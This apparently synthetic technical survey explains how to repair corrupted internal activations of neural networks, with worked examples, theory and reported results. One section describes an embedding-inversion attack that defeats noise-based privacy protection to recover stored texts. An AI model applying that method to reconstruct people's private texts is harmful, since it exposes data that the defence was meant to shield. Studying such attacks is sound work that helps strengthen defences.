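# Repairing corrupted internal representations of neural networks under distribution shift

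## What is a corrupted representation, and what counts as repairing it?

A neural network is a function made of layers. Each layer takes in a vector of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a constant, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the last layer produces useful output on the training data, such as the name of the object in a photograph or the next word of a sentence. The vector that a layer computes for one input is its activation, also called a hidden state or internal representation. A transformer, the design behind most current language and vision models, first splits the input into a sequence of tokens (pieces of words, or small square patches of an image), and each layer computes one activation per token. An embedding is an activation that represents a whole input, such as an image.

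Training fits a network's later layers to the activations that training inputs produce. When the network is given a photograph taken in fog, the first layer's output changes, and the change carries forward until some layer receives a vector unlike any it received in training. Accuracy falls, often even when a person can still see what the photograph shows. Two possible remedies are cleaning up the photograph and retraining the network. The research described here instead tries to move the activations back to where they should have been, without changing the input or the weights.

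### The network in symbols

Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks*, write the chain of layers in a form that serves for all of this. The input is $f^0(x) = x$, and layer $\ell$ computes

$$f^\ell(x) = \sigma(W^\ell f^{\ell-1}(x) + b^\ell),$$

where $W^\ell$ holds the weights, $b^\ell$ is the constant and $\sigma$ is the nonlinearity. A common choice for $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. (Transformer layers also mix information between tokens, but the definitions below carry over unchanged.)

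Let $x^c$ be a corrupted version of $x$. Then $f^\ell(x)$ is the clean activation, $f^\ell(x^c)$ is the corrupted activation, and the activation shift is the difference:

$$g^\ell(x) = f^\ell(x^c) - f^\ell(x).$$

A repair map $r$ takes the corrupted activation at a chosen layer and returns a vector that replaces it as input to the next layer. Ideally $r(f^\ell(x^c))$ equals $f^\ell(x)$, or at least works equally well as input to the later layers. The network's trained weights stay frozen. In deployment the map receives only the corrupted activation, because the clean image is not available.

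### Where the damage comes from

Trinh and colleagues define covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs at test time relative to the training data. Common corruptions are the best-studied case. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, degraded the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in 15 ways from four families:

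- noise: Gaussian (as in low light), shot (from the discrete nature of light), impulse (as from bit errors)
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog, brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruptions comes at five severities, which makes 75 test conditions. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions. This matters for repair maps because many are trained on corrupted examples, and the test may then contain the same corruptions.

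When the sensor or domain changes, such as to another camera or another maker's microscope, no formula converts the old inputs into the new ones. Usually nobody has images of the same scene from both the old and new sources.

Adversarial perturbations are small input changes chosen to make a particular network fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as the probability that the classifier $f$ gives the right label $y$, averaged over corruptions $c$, or $\mathbb{E}_{c}[P(f(c(x)) = y)]$. They define adversarial robustness as the lowest probability of a right label over all changes $\delta$ smaller than a budget $b$, or $\min_{\|\delta\| < b} P(f(x+\delta) = y)$. A repair can therefore achieve high corruption robustness while adversarial robustness remains low.

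The last source of damage is direct editing of activations, which is easy to overlook because the input can be ordinary. Researchers often edit activations to steer a model or to find out what a component does, and the edit can produce vectors that the later layers never received in training. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, added strong random noise to the embedding of a repeated name in sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". The noise largely stopped one component of the small language model GPT-2 from flagging the repetition, as it normally does. They call the evidence tentative. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, gives a similar warning about overwriting activations, especially with zeros. A repair map also edits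 activations, so it can cause this kind of damage as well as repair it.

### How a change travels through the layers

For a small corruption, a first-order expansion gives the shift at one layer in terms of the shift at the layer before:

$$g^\ell(x) \approx J^\ell \, W^\ell g^{\ell-1}(x).$$

The rule multiplies the incoming change by the weights, then scales each unit's result by the slope of the nonlinearity at the clean input. These slopes are the diagonal entries of $J^\ell$. For a ReLU unit, the slope is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Applying the rule layer by layer gives an estimate of the shift at any depth.

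As an example, suppose a layer has two inputs and two ReLU units. Unit one computes $x_1 - x_2$ and unit two computes $x_1 + x_2$, each followed by the ReLU. The clean input (1.0, 0.9) gives the activation (0.1, 1.9). A corruption adds (−0.1, +0.1), so the input becomes (0.9, 1.0). The values before the ReLU are then −0.1 and 1.9, and the activation is (0, 1.9). Unit one has switched off, while unit two is unchanged because the two input changes cancel in its sum. The expansion gives a shift of −0.2 for unit one, but the true shift is −0.1 because the ReLU stops at zero. If the final layer computes 20 times unit one minus 1 and answers "yes" to positive scores, the score goes from +1 to −1 and the answer flips.

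Weights can magnify a shift, but Trinh and colleagues note that nonlinearities such as the ReLU can weaken its signal in later layers. This may help robustness, but it makes repair harder. The uncorrupted input (0.95, 0.95) also produces (0, 1.9), and there the zero is correct. A repair map at this layer receives the same vector for both inputs and has to return the same answer, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

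### What the damage looks like in a trained network

Athreya and Rosen (2025), in *HOLE*, measured the effect on a whole set of activations. They took a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and gave it 200 test images, 20 per class, first clean and then under four of the common corruptions. At layer 11, the last encoder layer, they linked any two images whose activations were closer than a threshold. Images connected by a chain of links form one component. This is the simplest part of persistent homology, a method that tracks such components as the threshold grows. The figures below are means over three samples of images, at a threshold from the middle of the range.

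| Condition | Accuracy | Components | Global purity | Per-class purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.8% | 33 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Gaussian noise, severity 1 | 88.7% | 58 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Gaussian noise, severity 3 | 75.2% | 83 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Gaussian noise, severity 5 | 68.3% | 128 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| Motion blur, severity 5 | 81.8% | 94 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Fog, severity 5 | 75.8% | 94 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
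| JPEG compression, severity 5 | 80.0% | 89 | 0.96 | 0.56 |

Global purity is the share of images that belong to the majority class of their component. Per-class purity is the share of a class's images that fall in that class's largest component. Under the heaviest noise, average per-class purity drops from 87% to 37%, while global purity hardly changes. Athreya and Rosen conclude that the classes break into separate pieces instead of mixing with each other.

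The shattering is clear from the counts. The claim about mixing is weaker, because 128 components for 200 images leaves fewer than two images in each on average, and a component with one image is pure by definition. Athreya and Rosen prove this property of the measure. They also report the opposite case, in which classes collapsed early into a few large components and accuracy fell to 62% with 10% of pixels turned black or white.

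Athreya and Rosen's result fits the view that corruption pushes each image in its own direction, so that no single correction could undo it, but doesn't establish it. They measured the angles between activations (cosine distance), and adding one fixed vector to every activation can change those angles, even though it leaves the ordinary (Euclidean) distances unchanged.

### What a repair can aim for

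The most literal aim is to recover the clean vector. This requires paired clean and corrupted versions of the same input, and training usually minimises the squared distance between the repaired vector $r(f^\ell(x^c))$ and the clean vector $f^\ell(x)$. Pairs are easy to make for synthetic corruptions such as blur, which can be added to a photograph with a few lines of code, but they may not exist for a new sensor.

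A looser aim is to recover the distribution of clean vectors, so that the repaired activations as a collection resemble clean ones, for instance in the mean and spread of each coordinate. This requires only a batch of corrupted activations and either some unpaired clean activations or stored statistics of clean activations.

A repair can instead be trained to produce the right output, regardless of what the repaired vector looks like. This training needs either correct labels or the frozen network's own answers on clean inputs as targets. The second option again requires pairs of clean and corrupted inputs.

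Meeting one aim does not guarantee the others. A map that replaced every corrupted activation with the clean activation of some random other image would recover the distribution perfectly and get nearly every answer wrong. In the two-unit example, a repair could leave unit two far from its clean value and still restore the answer, because the final layer uses only unit one. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in practice. Matching the means and spreads of corrupted image activations to clean ones recovered most of the lost accuracy for a simple classifier that read one averaged vector per image, but essentially none for language models that read the image token by token.

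### Scoring a repair

Raw accuracy after repair is hard to compare between tests, because some corruptions do far more harm than others. The recovered fraction corrects for that:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{repaired score} - \text{corrupted score}}{\text{clean score} - \text{corrupted score}}.$$

A recovered fraction of 0 means the repair didn't help, 1 means full recovery, and a negative value means the repair did harm. Suppose a repair for the vision transformer above raised accuracy under the heaviest Gaussian noise from 68.3% to 90.3%. It would regain 22.0 of the 27.5 points lost relative to clean accuracy, for a recovered fraction of 0.8.

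The recovered fraction is unreliable when the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy is small. Under the mildest fog, the same network scores 95.2%, only 0.6 points below its clean accuracy. On a single set of 200 images, one more correct answer would raise accuracy by half a point and the recovered fraction by more than 0.8. The fraction also doesn't measure how a repair affects performance on clean inputs, which needs a separate test.

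### Activation patching as an oracle

Before building a repair map for a site in a network, we can use activation patching to test what a perfect one would achieve there. The method uses the actual clean activation, which a repair map would have to estimate. As Zhang and Nanda describe it, the experimenter runs the network on the clean input and stores the activations, runs it on the corrupted input, then runs the corrupted input again with one component's activation replaced by its stored clean value. If the output returns to normal, restoring that component was enough. They score the result with the same ratio as the recovered fraction, applied to the difference between the network's scores for the right and wrong answers.

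Patching a complete layer reveals very little, because everything downstream depends on that layer alone and the clean output comes back automatically. Piórczyński and colleagues use this as a check on their code. Patching only part of a layer, such as one branch, a few tokens or some of the coordinates, is more informative. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) patches the token positions that a misspelling or a replaced word has changed, patches all the other positions in a separate run, and measures how much each patch changes the model's output. It leaves out corruptions that add or delete tokens, because the clean and corrupted positions then no longer line up. *Lost in Reordering* (2026) patches clean activations into runs on reordered Hindi and Malayalam prompts and counts how often the correct answer returns.

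A component can get a low patching score even if it is damaged and important. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a component C that works only if both A and B are intact. If both are corrupted, patching only one of them has no effect. They recommend also running the experiment in reverse, copying corrupted activations into a clean run, to show what the network needs to keep working.

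Piórczyński and colleagues treat the patching score as an upper bound on what any correction at that site can achieve. This is right for repairs meant to restore the clean vector, but less obviously right for repairs meant to restore the output. If the output is A + B and corruption has lowered both terms by 1, patching A with its clean value recovers half the drop, but setting A to 1 above its clean value would recover all of it.

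### Cleaning the input and retraining the weights

Input cleaning happens before the first layer. Its large advantage is that a cleaned image works with any network, whereas a repair map is specific to one site in one network. But the cleaner has to restore pixels, including much detail that the network would have discarded.

Retraining changes the weights so that corrupted inputs give good answers directly. It needs access to the weights and enough suitable data, and the improvement may not generalize to other corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on one type of blur did not carry over to other types. Test-time adaptation adjusts a deployed model using only unlabelled test inputs. Some of its methods update weights, as retraining does, and others edit activations.

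The distinction between repair and retraining depends partly on where the change is stored. If the repair map is linear plus a constant, $r(a) = Aa + c$, then the next layer computes $W(Aa + c) + b = (WA)a + (Wc + b)$, which is the same as an ordinary layer with weights $WA$ and bias $Wc + b$. The remaining difference is practical, since an operator can remove the map when the input is clean and recover the original network exactly.

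## What can a repair recover in principle?

A repair map receives only the corrupted activation, so no amount of training will let it recover information that the corruption has erased. But a network can also fail when the activation still contains the information needed for the correct answer, and a repair could fix that kind of failure.

### The ceiling

Write $a$ for the clean activation at some layer, $\tilde a$ for the corrupted one and $y$ for the right answer. The mutual information $I(y;\tilde a)$ measures how far an observer's uncertainty about $y$ falls, on average, once the observer sees $\tilde a$. It is zero if the two are independent. By the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, every repair map $r$ satisfies

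$$I(y; r(\tilde a)) \le I(y; \tilde a).$$

An invertible map keeps all the information. A map that sends different vectors to the same place may lose some.

Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove the matching statement about accuracy for two classes: the best possible classifier of the processed data makes at least as many errors as the best possible classifier of the raw data. This holds because any classifier that reads $r(\tilde a)$ is also a classifier of $\tilde a$ that applies $r$ first, so the best classifier of $\tilde a$ cannot do worse.

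A corruption can destroy information without raising the lowest achievable error. Liu, Zhang and Xiong prove in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2019) that this minimum rises only if the corruption can turn originals with different best answers into the same corrupted signal. This happened in the previous section's ReLU example, where a "yes" input and a "no" input ended up with the same activation. If the two inputs are equally common, every repair at that layer gets half of them wrong.

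If the repair map receives a batch of other test activations as well as $\tilde a$, the limit is the information in $\tilde a$ and the batch together. This can be higher than the limit for $\tilde a$ alone, because the batch may reveal how the corruption affects activations in general.

### Why repair can help anyway

In a simple example, one coordinate is near −1 for cats and near +1 for dogs, and the next layer outputs "dog" whenever the coordinate is positive. If a corruption adds 5 to the coordinate, its value is near 4 for cats and near 6 for dogs, so the network outputs "dog" for both. No information is missing, because anyone who knew about the shift could still separate the classes perfectly, and subtracting 5 restores every original output.

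Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn this into a definition. They fix a family $\mathcal V$ of predictors that a limited reader may use. Let $H_{\mathcal V}(y)$ be the lowest average log loss that any predictor in the family achieves without seeing the activation, and $H_{\mathcal V}(y \mid \tilde a)$ the lowest it achieves after seeing it. The usable information is the improvement:

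$$I_{\mathcal V}(\tilde a \to y) = H_{\mathcal V}(y) - H_{\mathcal V}(y \mid \tilde a).$$

If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information, which processing cannot raise. With a smaller family, processing can raise usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which carries the same information as the plain text for a reader with unlimited computing power, but almost none for anyone else until somebody decrypts it. They describe the computation as creating usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) states more carefully that processing a signal creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. For a frozen network, the family is very small because the later layers apply one fixed function.

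Retraining the later layers is therefore an alternative to repair. When the degradation is known, Liu and colleagues recommend training a classifier on simulated degraded signals and skipping restoration. That advice is right with unlimited data, but Turgeman and Tirer show that cleaning the signals first can still help when data is limited, even if the training and test data have the same distribution and the classifier learns from the cleaned data.

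They study two classes of points scattered around opposite centres in $d$ dimensions. The classifier estimates each centre from $N$ training points and picks the nearer one. The processing step drops dimensions in which the classes do not differ. For a class separation $S$ (the squared distance of each centre from the origin, divided by the noise variance), the error is approximately

$$Q\left(\frac{\sqrt S}{\sqrt{\left(\frac{d}{2S}+1\right)\frac1N+\frac{d}{4S N^2}+1}}\right),$$

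where $Q(t)$ is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds $t$. Put in $S = 0.5625$ and 5,000 points per class. With 2,000 dimensions the formula gives an error of 26.0%. Halving the dimensions lowers it to 24.5%, while the best possible classifier, which knows the true centres, has an error of 22.7% either way. As $N$ grows, both learned classifiers approach that figure and the benefit disappears.

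This gain is modest and comes from a setting without distribution shift. For a pre-trained classifier under shift, Turgeman and Tirer regard it as obvious that processing should help if it narrows the gap to the training data. The cats-and-dogs example is consistent with this, but the rest of this section gives two reasons for caution. A map can bring each vector closer to its clean value without changing any of the classifier's answers, and it can also make the two distributions match exactly while leaving every answer wrong.

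### The best map for squared error

Suppose the aim is the literal one, to make $r(\tilde a)$ as close as possible to $a$ in average squared distance. Fix one corrupted value and let $m(\tilde a) = \mathbb E[a \mid \tilde a]$ be the average of all the clean activations that could have led to it, weighted by their probability. If the map returns some vector $v$ there, the expected error splits in two:

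$$\mathbb E\big[\|v-a\|^2 \mid \tilde a\big] = \|v-m(\tilde a)\|^2 + \mathbb E\big[\|m(\tilde a)-a\|^2 \mid \tilde a\big].$$

The cross term vanishes because $a - m(\tilde a)$ averages to zero. The second term doesn't depend on $v$, so the best choice is the conditional mean, $v = m(\tilde a)$. The second term is the error that remains after this best possible repair.

Suppose a clean coordinate $a$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the corruption adds independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. The corrupted coordinate $\tilde a$ has variance 2 and covariance 1 with $a$, so the conditional mean of $a$ given $\tilde a$ is $\tilde a/2$. Using this as the repair leaves a mean squared error of 0.5, and no other method can do better. *Looks Too Good To Be True* (2024) cites a general lower bound on squared error, $\frac{1}{2\pi e}e^{2h(a|\tilde a)}$, where $h(a|\tilde a)$ is the entropy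 of the clean value given the corrupted one. In this example, the bound is also exactly 0.5.

The factor of one half is where knowledge of clean activations enters. If clean values had variance $s^2$ and the noise had variance $\sigma^2$, the best factor would be $s^2/(s^2+\sigma^2)$. With a clean variance of 9 and the same noise it would be 0.9, because a large corrupted value is then much more likely to be genuine. A map can get this knowledge from paired examples or from a model of the clean distribution. (For Gaussian noise, the gradient of the log density of the corrupted activations also gives the conditional mean, which later methods exploit.)

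Halving pulls the repaired values toward the average, an effect called shrinkage, and leaves them with variance 0.5, half that of the clean values. Ridge regression, a standard way to fit a linear repair to paired data, also shrinks its outputs. Dividing by $\sqrt2$ instead gives outputs that have variance 1 and follow the clean distribution exactly. The squared error of this repair is $2-\sqrt2$, or about 0.59.

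A third option, posterior sampling, is to return a random draw from the clean values that could have produced $\tilde a$. The table compares the three options. Its last two columns are computed for a later layer that depends on whether the clean value was above 0 or above 1.

| Repair | Variance of output | Squared error | Wrong about "above 0" | Wrong about "above 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 25% | 18% |
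| Divide by 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 13% |
| Divide by √2 | 1 | 0.59 | 25% | 15% |
| Posterior sampling | 1 | 1 | 33% | 19% |

Neither division changes any signs. A decision that depends on the sign is therefore wrong a quarter of the time both before and after the repair, even though the squared error has fallen by half, because the noise destroyed that information. The repair does improve decisions that use the threshold at 1, because noise pushes too many values past the threshold and shrinking pulls most of them back. So we can't predict from a large drop in squared error whether accuracy will improve, since that depends on what the frozen layers do with the vector.

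### Accurate vectors and natural-looking vectors

The choice between dividing by 2 and dividing by $\sqrt2$ is a small case of a general conflict. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved that an image restoration method near the limit of what is achievable can become more accurate only if its outputs, as a collection, become less like real images, and vice versa. In one of their examples, the clean value is always −1, 0 or 1 and the noise is Gaussian with variance 1. If the three values are equally likely and the corrupted value is 0.5, the conditional mean is about 0.27, which is not a possible clean value. They make the same point with handwritten digits, where the conditional mean of a very noisy digit is a blur of several digits.

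A repair map that minimizes expected error may therefore output a vector off the activation manifold, where the later layers have had no training. Choosing the most likely clean value doesn't avoid the problem. In the same example, this rule never returns 0 if −1 and 1 are sufficiently more common than 0.

Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, work out the price. They measure the mismatch between two distributions by the Wasserstein-2 distance, the smallest root-mean-square distance that values must move to turn one distribution into the other. Let $D^*$ be the squared error of the conditional mean and $P^*$ the mismatch of its outputs. The lowest error possible with a mismatch of at most $P$ is then

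$$D(P) = D^* + (P^*-P)^2 \quad\text{for } P \le P^*.$$

In the Gaussian case, $D^* = 0.5$ and $P^* = 1-1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.29$. Removing the mismatch entirely adds about 0.09 to the error, which gives the 0.59 in the table. Making outputs perfectly natural never adds more than $D^*$, so it at most doubles the error. Posterior sampling always doubles it, but Freirich and colleagues argue that a natural-looking repair with less error usually exists. They also prove that the best compromises between the two extreme repairs are weighted averages of them, which here means dividing by a number between $\sqrt2$ and 2.

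Liu and colleagues add the error rate of a fixed classifier as a third quantity and conclude that a repair cannot minimise all three at once. Their theorem establishes something a little weaker, that relaxing the demands on accuracy or naturalness never raises the lowest achievable error rate. In the table's "above 0" column, relaxing them does not lower it either. Their advice to train a repair on the classifier's errors, if its purpose is to serve that classifier, still seems right.

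### Why unpaired data leave the map undetermined

So far we have assumed that we know how clean and corrupted values correspond. With unpaired data, we have only a collection of clean values and a collection of corrupted ones. In the cats and dogs example, suppose we don't know what the corruption does. The clean activations form clusters at −1 and +1, the corrupted ones form clusters at 4 and 6, and all four clusters are symmetric and equal in size.

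Suppose a clean feature separates cats from dogs using the values −1 and +1, which are equally common, and the corrupted feature takes the values 4 and 6. Subtracting 5 from the corrupted value sends 4 to −1 and 6 to +1, while subtracting the corrupted value from 5 sends 4 to +1 and 6 to −1. Both maps are invertible and reproduce the clean distribution exactly. If the corruption added 5, the first map recovers every original value and the second swaps cats and dogs. If the corruption flipped the sign and then added 5, the second map is correct and the first swaps them. Collecting more unpaired data doesn't help, because the clean and corrupted distributions are the same in both cases.

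Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* that if a transformation rearranges the values of a distribution but leaves the distribution unchanged, combining it with the right map gives another map that matches equally well. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$, the mirror image $x \mapsto -x+2\mu$ is one such transformation. They cite earlier proofs that such transformations exist for all continuous distributions under mild conditions. In many dimensions the ambiguity is much larger, since every rotation about the mean leaves a Gaussian with equal variance in all directions unchanged. The ambiguity also affects trained systems. When Shrestha and colleagues used existing matching methods to translate upright handwritten digits into rotated ones, a 7 came out as a different digit.

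Something besides the two distributions has to settle the matter, and there are several candidates.

- **A restricted family of maps.** If the repair may only add a constant, subtracting 5 is the only map that works. Allowing a positive rescaling as well changes nothing here. The restriction assumes that the corruption didn't flip anything.
- **Least movement.** Subtracting 5 moves every point by 5, for a mean squared distance of 25. The other map moves one cluster by 3 and the other by 7, for a mean of 29. Optimal transport, which picks the cheapest matching map, therefore subtracts 5. This is a preference for small corrections and gives the wrong answer if the corruption really was a flip.
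- **Labels.** If we know which corrupted activations are cats, we can match cats to cats and dogs to dogs, and the swap no longer fits. The theory behind *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) needs at least two such pairs of groups, plus conditions on how the groups differ.
- **A few pairs.** One example known to have moved from −1 to 4 rules out the swap.

A single pair is enough to identify the true map in one dimension, but normally not in thousands. Shrestha and colleagues prove that it is enough if the map is also sparse, meaning that each input coordinate affects only some output coordinates and is the only input that affects every output in some group. Their method searches the maps that match the distributions for the one whose Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of each output with respect to each input, has the fewest nonzero entries. Sparsity narrows the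 candidates to maps that differ from the true one only by reordering the coordinates and transforming each separately. Matching the distributions leaves a finite number of those transformations, and a randomly chosen pair then eliminates all the wrong candidates with probability one. In practice, they suggest up to ten pairs for images of 128 by 128 pixels.

Much of this may not apply to activations. The proof assumes a deterministic, invertible change, which excludes random noise. Shrestha and colleagues defend the sparsity assumption by noting that many changes to images are local, but a deep layer mixes information from the whole input, so a corruption could easily affect all of that layer's coordinates together.

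### Reading text back from noisy embeddings

Privacy research offers a test of how much information a noisy vector retains. Companies store texts as embeddings, and attackers can train a decoder to turn an embedding back into text. A common defence adds a little random noise to each embedding before releasing it. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests this defence with an attack called DAEI. The attacker can submit texts to the embedding system but sees only noisy embeddings, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01 on every coordinate.

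The attacker has no clean embeddings to train a denoiser $h$ on. Wang and colleagues get around this with Stein's unbiased risk estimate,

$$\|h(\tilde a)-\tilde a\|^2 + 2\sigma^2\, \mathrm{div}\, h(\tilde a) - d\sigma^2,$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates and $\mathrm{div}\, h$ adds up the slope of each output coordinate with respect to the same input coordinate. On average over Gaussian noise of known variance $\sigma^2$, this equals the squared distance to the clean vector, although the clean vector appears nowhere in it. The earlier example makes a good check. For a map that multiplies by $k$, the estimate averages $2(1-k)^2 + 2k - 1$, which is smallest at $k = 1/2$ and equals 0.5 there.

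They then trained a text decoder on the denoised embeddings and tuned the denoiser and decoder together. They also added a corrector, which compares the embedding of the guessed text with the target embedding and revises the guess. The training data came from a pool of up to seven million texts. The table gives results for two embedding models, GTR and GTE. BLEU measures the overlap of short word sequences with the original text, and F1 measures the overlap of individual words.

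| Setting | GTR BLEU | GTR F1 | GTE BLEU | GTE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder trained and tested on clean embeddings | 0.625 | 0.866 | 0.439 | 0.762 |
| Trained on clean, tested on noisy | 0.135 | 0.501 | 0.085 | 0.322 |
| Trained and tested on noisy | 0.192 | 0.581 | 0.125 | 0.396 |
| Denoiser trained separately | 0.362 | 0.721 | 0.269 | 0.585 |
| Full DAEI | 0.488 | 0.772 | 0.315 | 0.634 |

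The full attack reaches 78.0% of the clean BLEU score and 89.2% of the clean F1 score on GTR, and 71.7% and 83.2% on GTE. The recovered fraction for BLEU, measured from the second row, is lower, at 0.72 on GTR and 0.65 on GTE. It doesn't measure repair alone, because the decoder changed along with the embeddings.

By the data-processing inequality, the denoiser added no information about the text. Any information in its output was already in the noisy embeddings, but the decoder trained directly on them failed to use it. One reason, specific to this attack, is that the attack's corrector compares two noisy embeddings, so their difference has twice the noise variance of either one.

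The results also fit Liu and colleagues' advice to train for the final task. The separately trained denoiser cut the squared distance to the clean embeddings by 29.2% on GTR. After joint tuning, its outputs were slightly farther from the clean embeddings, but the text was better. The decoder also received further training in the same step, which may explain some of the improvement.

Noise of this kind is about the easiest corruption to undo. It has zero mean and a known size and shape, it affects each coordinate independently, and it is added after the network has finished computing. The attack tolerated some error in the assumed size. With noise of 0.02 instead of 0.01, BLEU on GTR fell only from 0.488 to 0.397. Wang and colleagues did not test other shapes, and their risk estimate is valid only for Gaussian noise. Blur or fog removes detail before the first layer, and the resulting activation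 shift depends on the image, so a similar share of the information may not survive.

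## Can matching the statistics of clean activations undo the damage?

The denoiser in that attack relied on knowledge of the noise's size and shape. The operator of a deployed network seldom knows how incoming images were corrupted, but can measure how their activations differ as a group from clean ones and try to remove the difference. Methods for doing this differ in whether they match the clean distribution's mean, spread, correlations or full shape.

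### Re-estimating batch-normalisation statistics

The oldest version uses machinery that many image networks already contain. A batch-normalisation layer turns each value $x$ of a coordinate into

$$\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta,$$

where training sets $\gamma$ and $\beta$. During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the current batch. Afterwards the layer uses fixed values estimated from the training data, and these no longer fit when the images are corrupted.

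Suppose a coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on clean images, and mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 on corrupted ones. A corrupted value of 2.5 is one standard deviation above the corrupted mean. If the layer normalizes with the stored clean statistics, it outputs $2.5\gamma+\beta$, as if the value were extreme. If it uses statistics from the corrupted images instead, it outputs $\gamma+\beta$, the same as for a clean value of 1.

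Li and colleagues proposed this replacement in 2017 under the name AdaBN, and Schneider and colleagues adapted normalisation to common corruptions in 2020, work that Fuchs, Knoll and Pernkopf (2021) cite as a predecessor in *Distribution Mismatch Correction for Improved Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*. The method involves no training, yet in *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*, Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2021) found that it raised accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 57.8% to 80.4%. Clean accuracy was 95.3%, so the recovered fraction is 0.60. On CAMELYON17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, it raised accuracy at four unfamiliar hospitals from 55.8% to 84.0%, compared with 99.3% at the original one.

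Matching clean statistics can also lower accuracy under some corruptions. In *NEO*, Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues (2025) tested a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted ImageNet images. Updating the batch-normalisation layers and centring the final embedding raised average accuracy from 23.7% to 31.5%. Accuracy rose from 29.6% to 56.1% under fog, but fell from 21.0% to 13.9% under Gaussian noise and from 45.9% to 39.8% under JPEG compression. Centring alone slightly improved accuracy under noise and JPEG compression, so the losses come from the batch-normalisation update. That update also can't be used on standard vision transformers, which have no batch-normalisation layers.

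### Subtracting one vector

NEO (ICLR 2026) edits only the embedding passed to the final linear classifier. It keeps a running average of all test embeddings so far and subtracts that average from each new one.

The correct vector to subtract is the corrupted mean minus the clean mean, but NEO has no clean data. Murphy and colleagues avoid the need for it by relying on neural collapse, a pattern that tends to appear late in training. The embeddings of each class gather around a centre, and the centres spread out evenly around their common mean. In an idealised model with equally common classes, cross-entropy loss and regularised weights, that common mean is zero, so the mean of the corrupted embeddings equals the shift.

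To test this on a real vision transformer, they wrote each corrupted embedding as

$$h(\tilde x) = h(x) + \Delta_G + \Delta_c + \delta,$$

where $\Delta_G$ is the shift shared by all images, $\Delta_c$ is the further shift shared by a class and $\delta$ is whatever remains. Under the heaviest Gaussian noise, the average cosine similarity between corrupted and clean embeddings was −0.44, so they pointed in largely opposite directions. Subtracting the true $\Delta_G$ raised it to 0.51, and subtracting the corrupted mean raised it to 0.49. The zero-mean assumption therefore costs very little here.

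The effect on accuracy is much smaller. Under Gaussian noise, NEO raised the same model's accuracy from 57.0% to 57.7%. This is probably because the classifier picks the class with the highest score, and a shared shift that adds about the same amount to every score hardly changes which class that is, however far it turns the embedding. Removing the shift therefore corrects few mistakes.

Averaged over the 15 corruptions, with 512 images of each, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 59.2%. (The paper's abstract attributes the same gain to a single batch of 64.) Nearly half of the improvement comes from reduced contrast, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 58.2%. The average gain on the other 14 corruptions is 2.0 points. Accuracy did not fall on any corruption, and the extra time and memory required were negligible.

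### Matching spread and correlations

Centring turns the corrupted value of 2.5 into 0.5, but the clean value in the same relative position is 1. The remaining error comes from the spread, which the per-coordinate affine map also corrects:

$$T(x) = \mu_{\text{clean}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{clean}}}{\sigma_{\text{corrupted}}}\,(x-\mu_{\text{corrupted}}).$$

Here $T(2.5) = 0 + (1/0.5)(2.5-2) = 1$. Re-estimated batch normalisation applies this affine map implicitly, but the map works at any layer of any network if clean statistics have been stored. Piórczyński and colleagues call it Gaussian-AcT because it is the optimal transport map between two Gaussian distributions with independent coordinates, meaning the map that turns one into the other with the least movement. It is the map mentioned earlier that helped a simple classifier but not multimodal language models.

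Matching the mean and spread of clean activations doesn't guarantee that each value is correct. In the earlier Gaussian example, the matching map divides by $\sqrt2$, which leaves every sign error uncorrected.

The affine map also ignores relationships between coordinates. Suppose two coordinates are uncorrelated when clean, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and corruption gives them a correlation of 0.8 without changing their means or variances. The affine map then does nothing, but whitening and colouring can correct the correlation. Whitening rescales the data until the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and colouring then gives them the clean covariance. In this example, the corrupted data has variance 1.8 along (1, 1) and 0.2 along (1, −1). Whitening divides by the square roots of those variances, so it moves (1, 1) to about (0.75, 0.75) and (1, −1) to about (2.24, −2.24).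 Colouring changes nothing further because the clean covariance is the identity.

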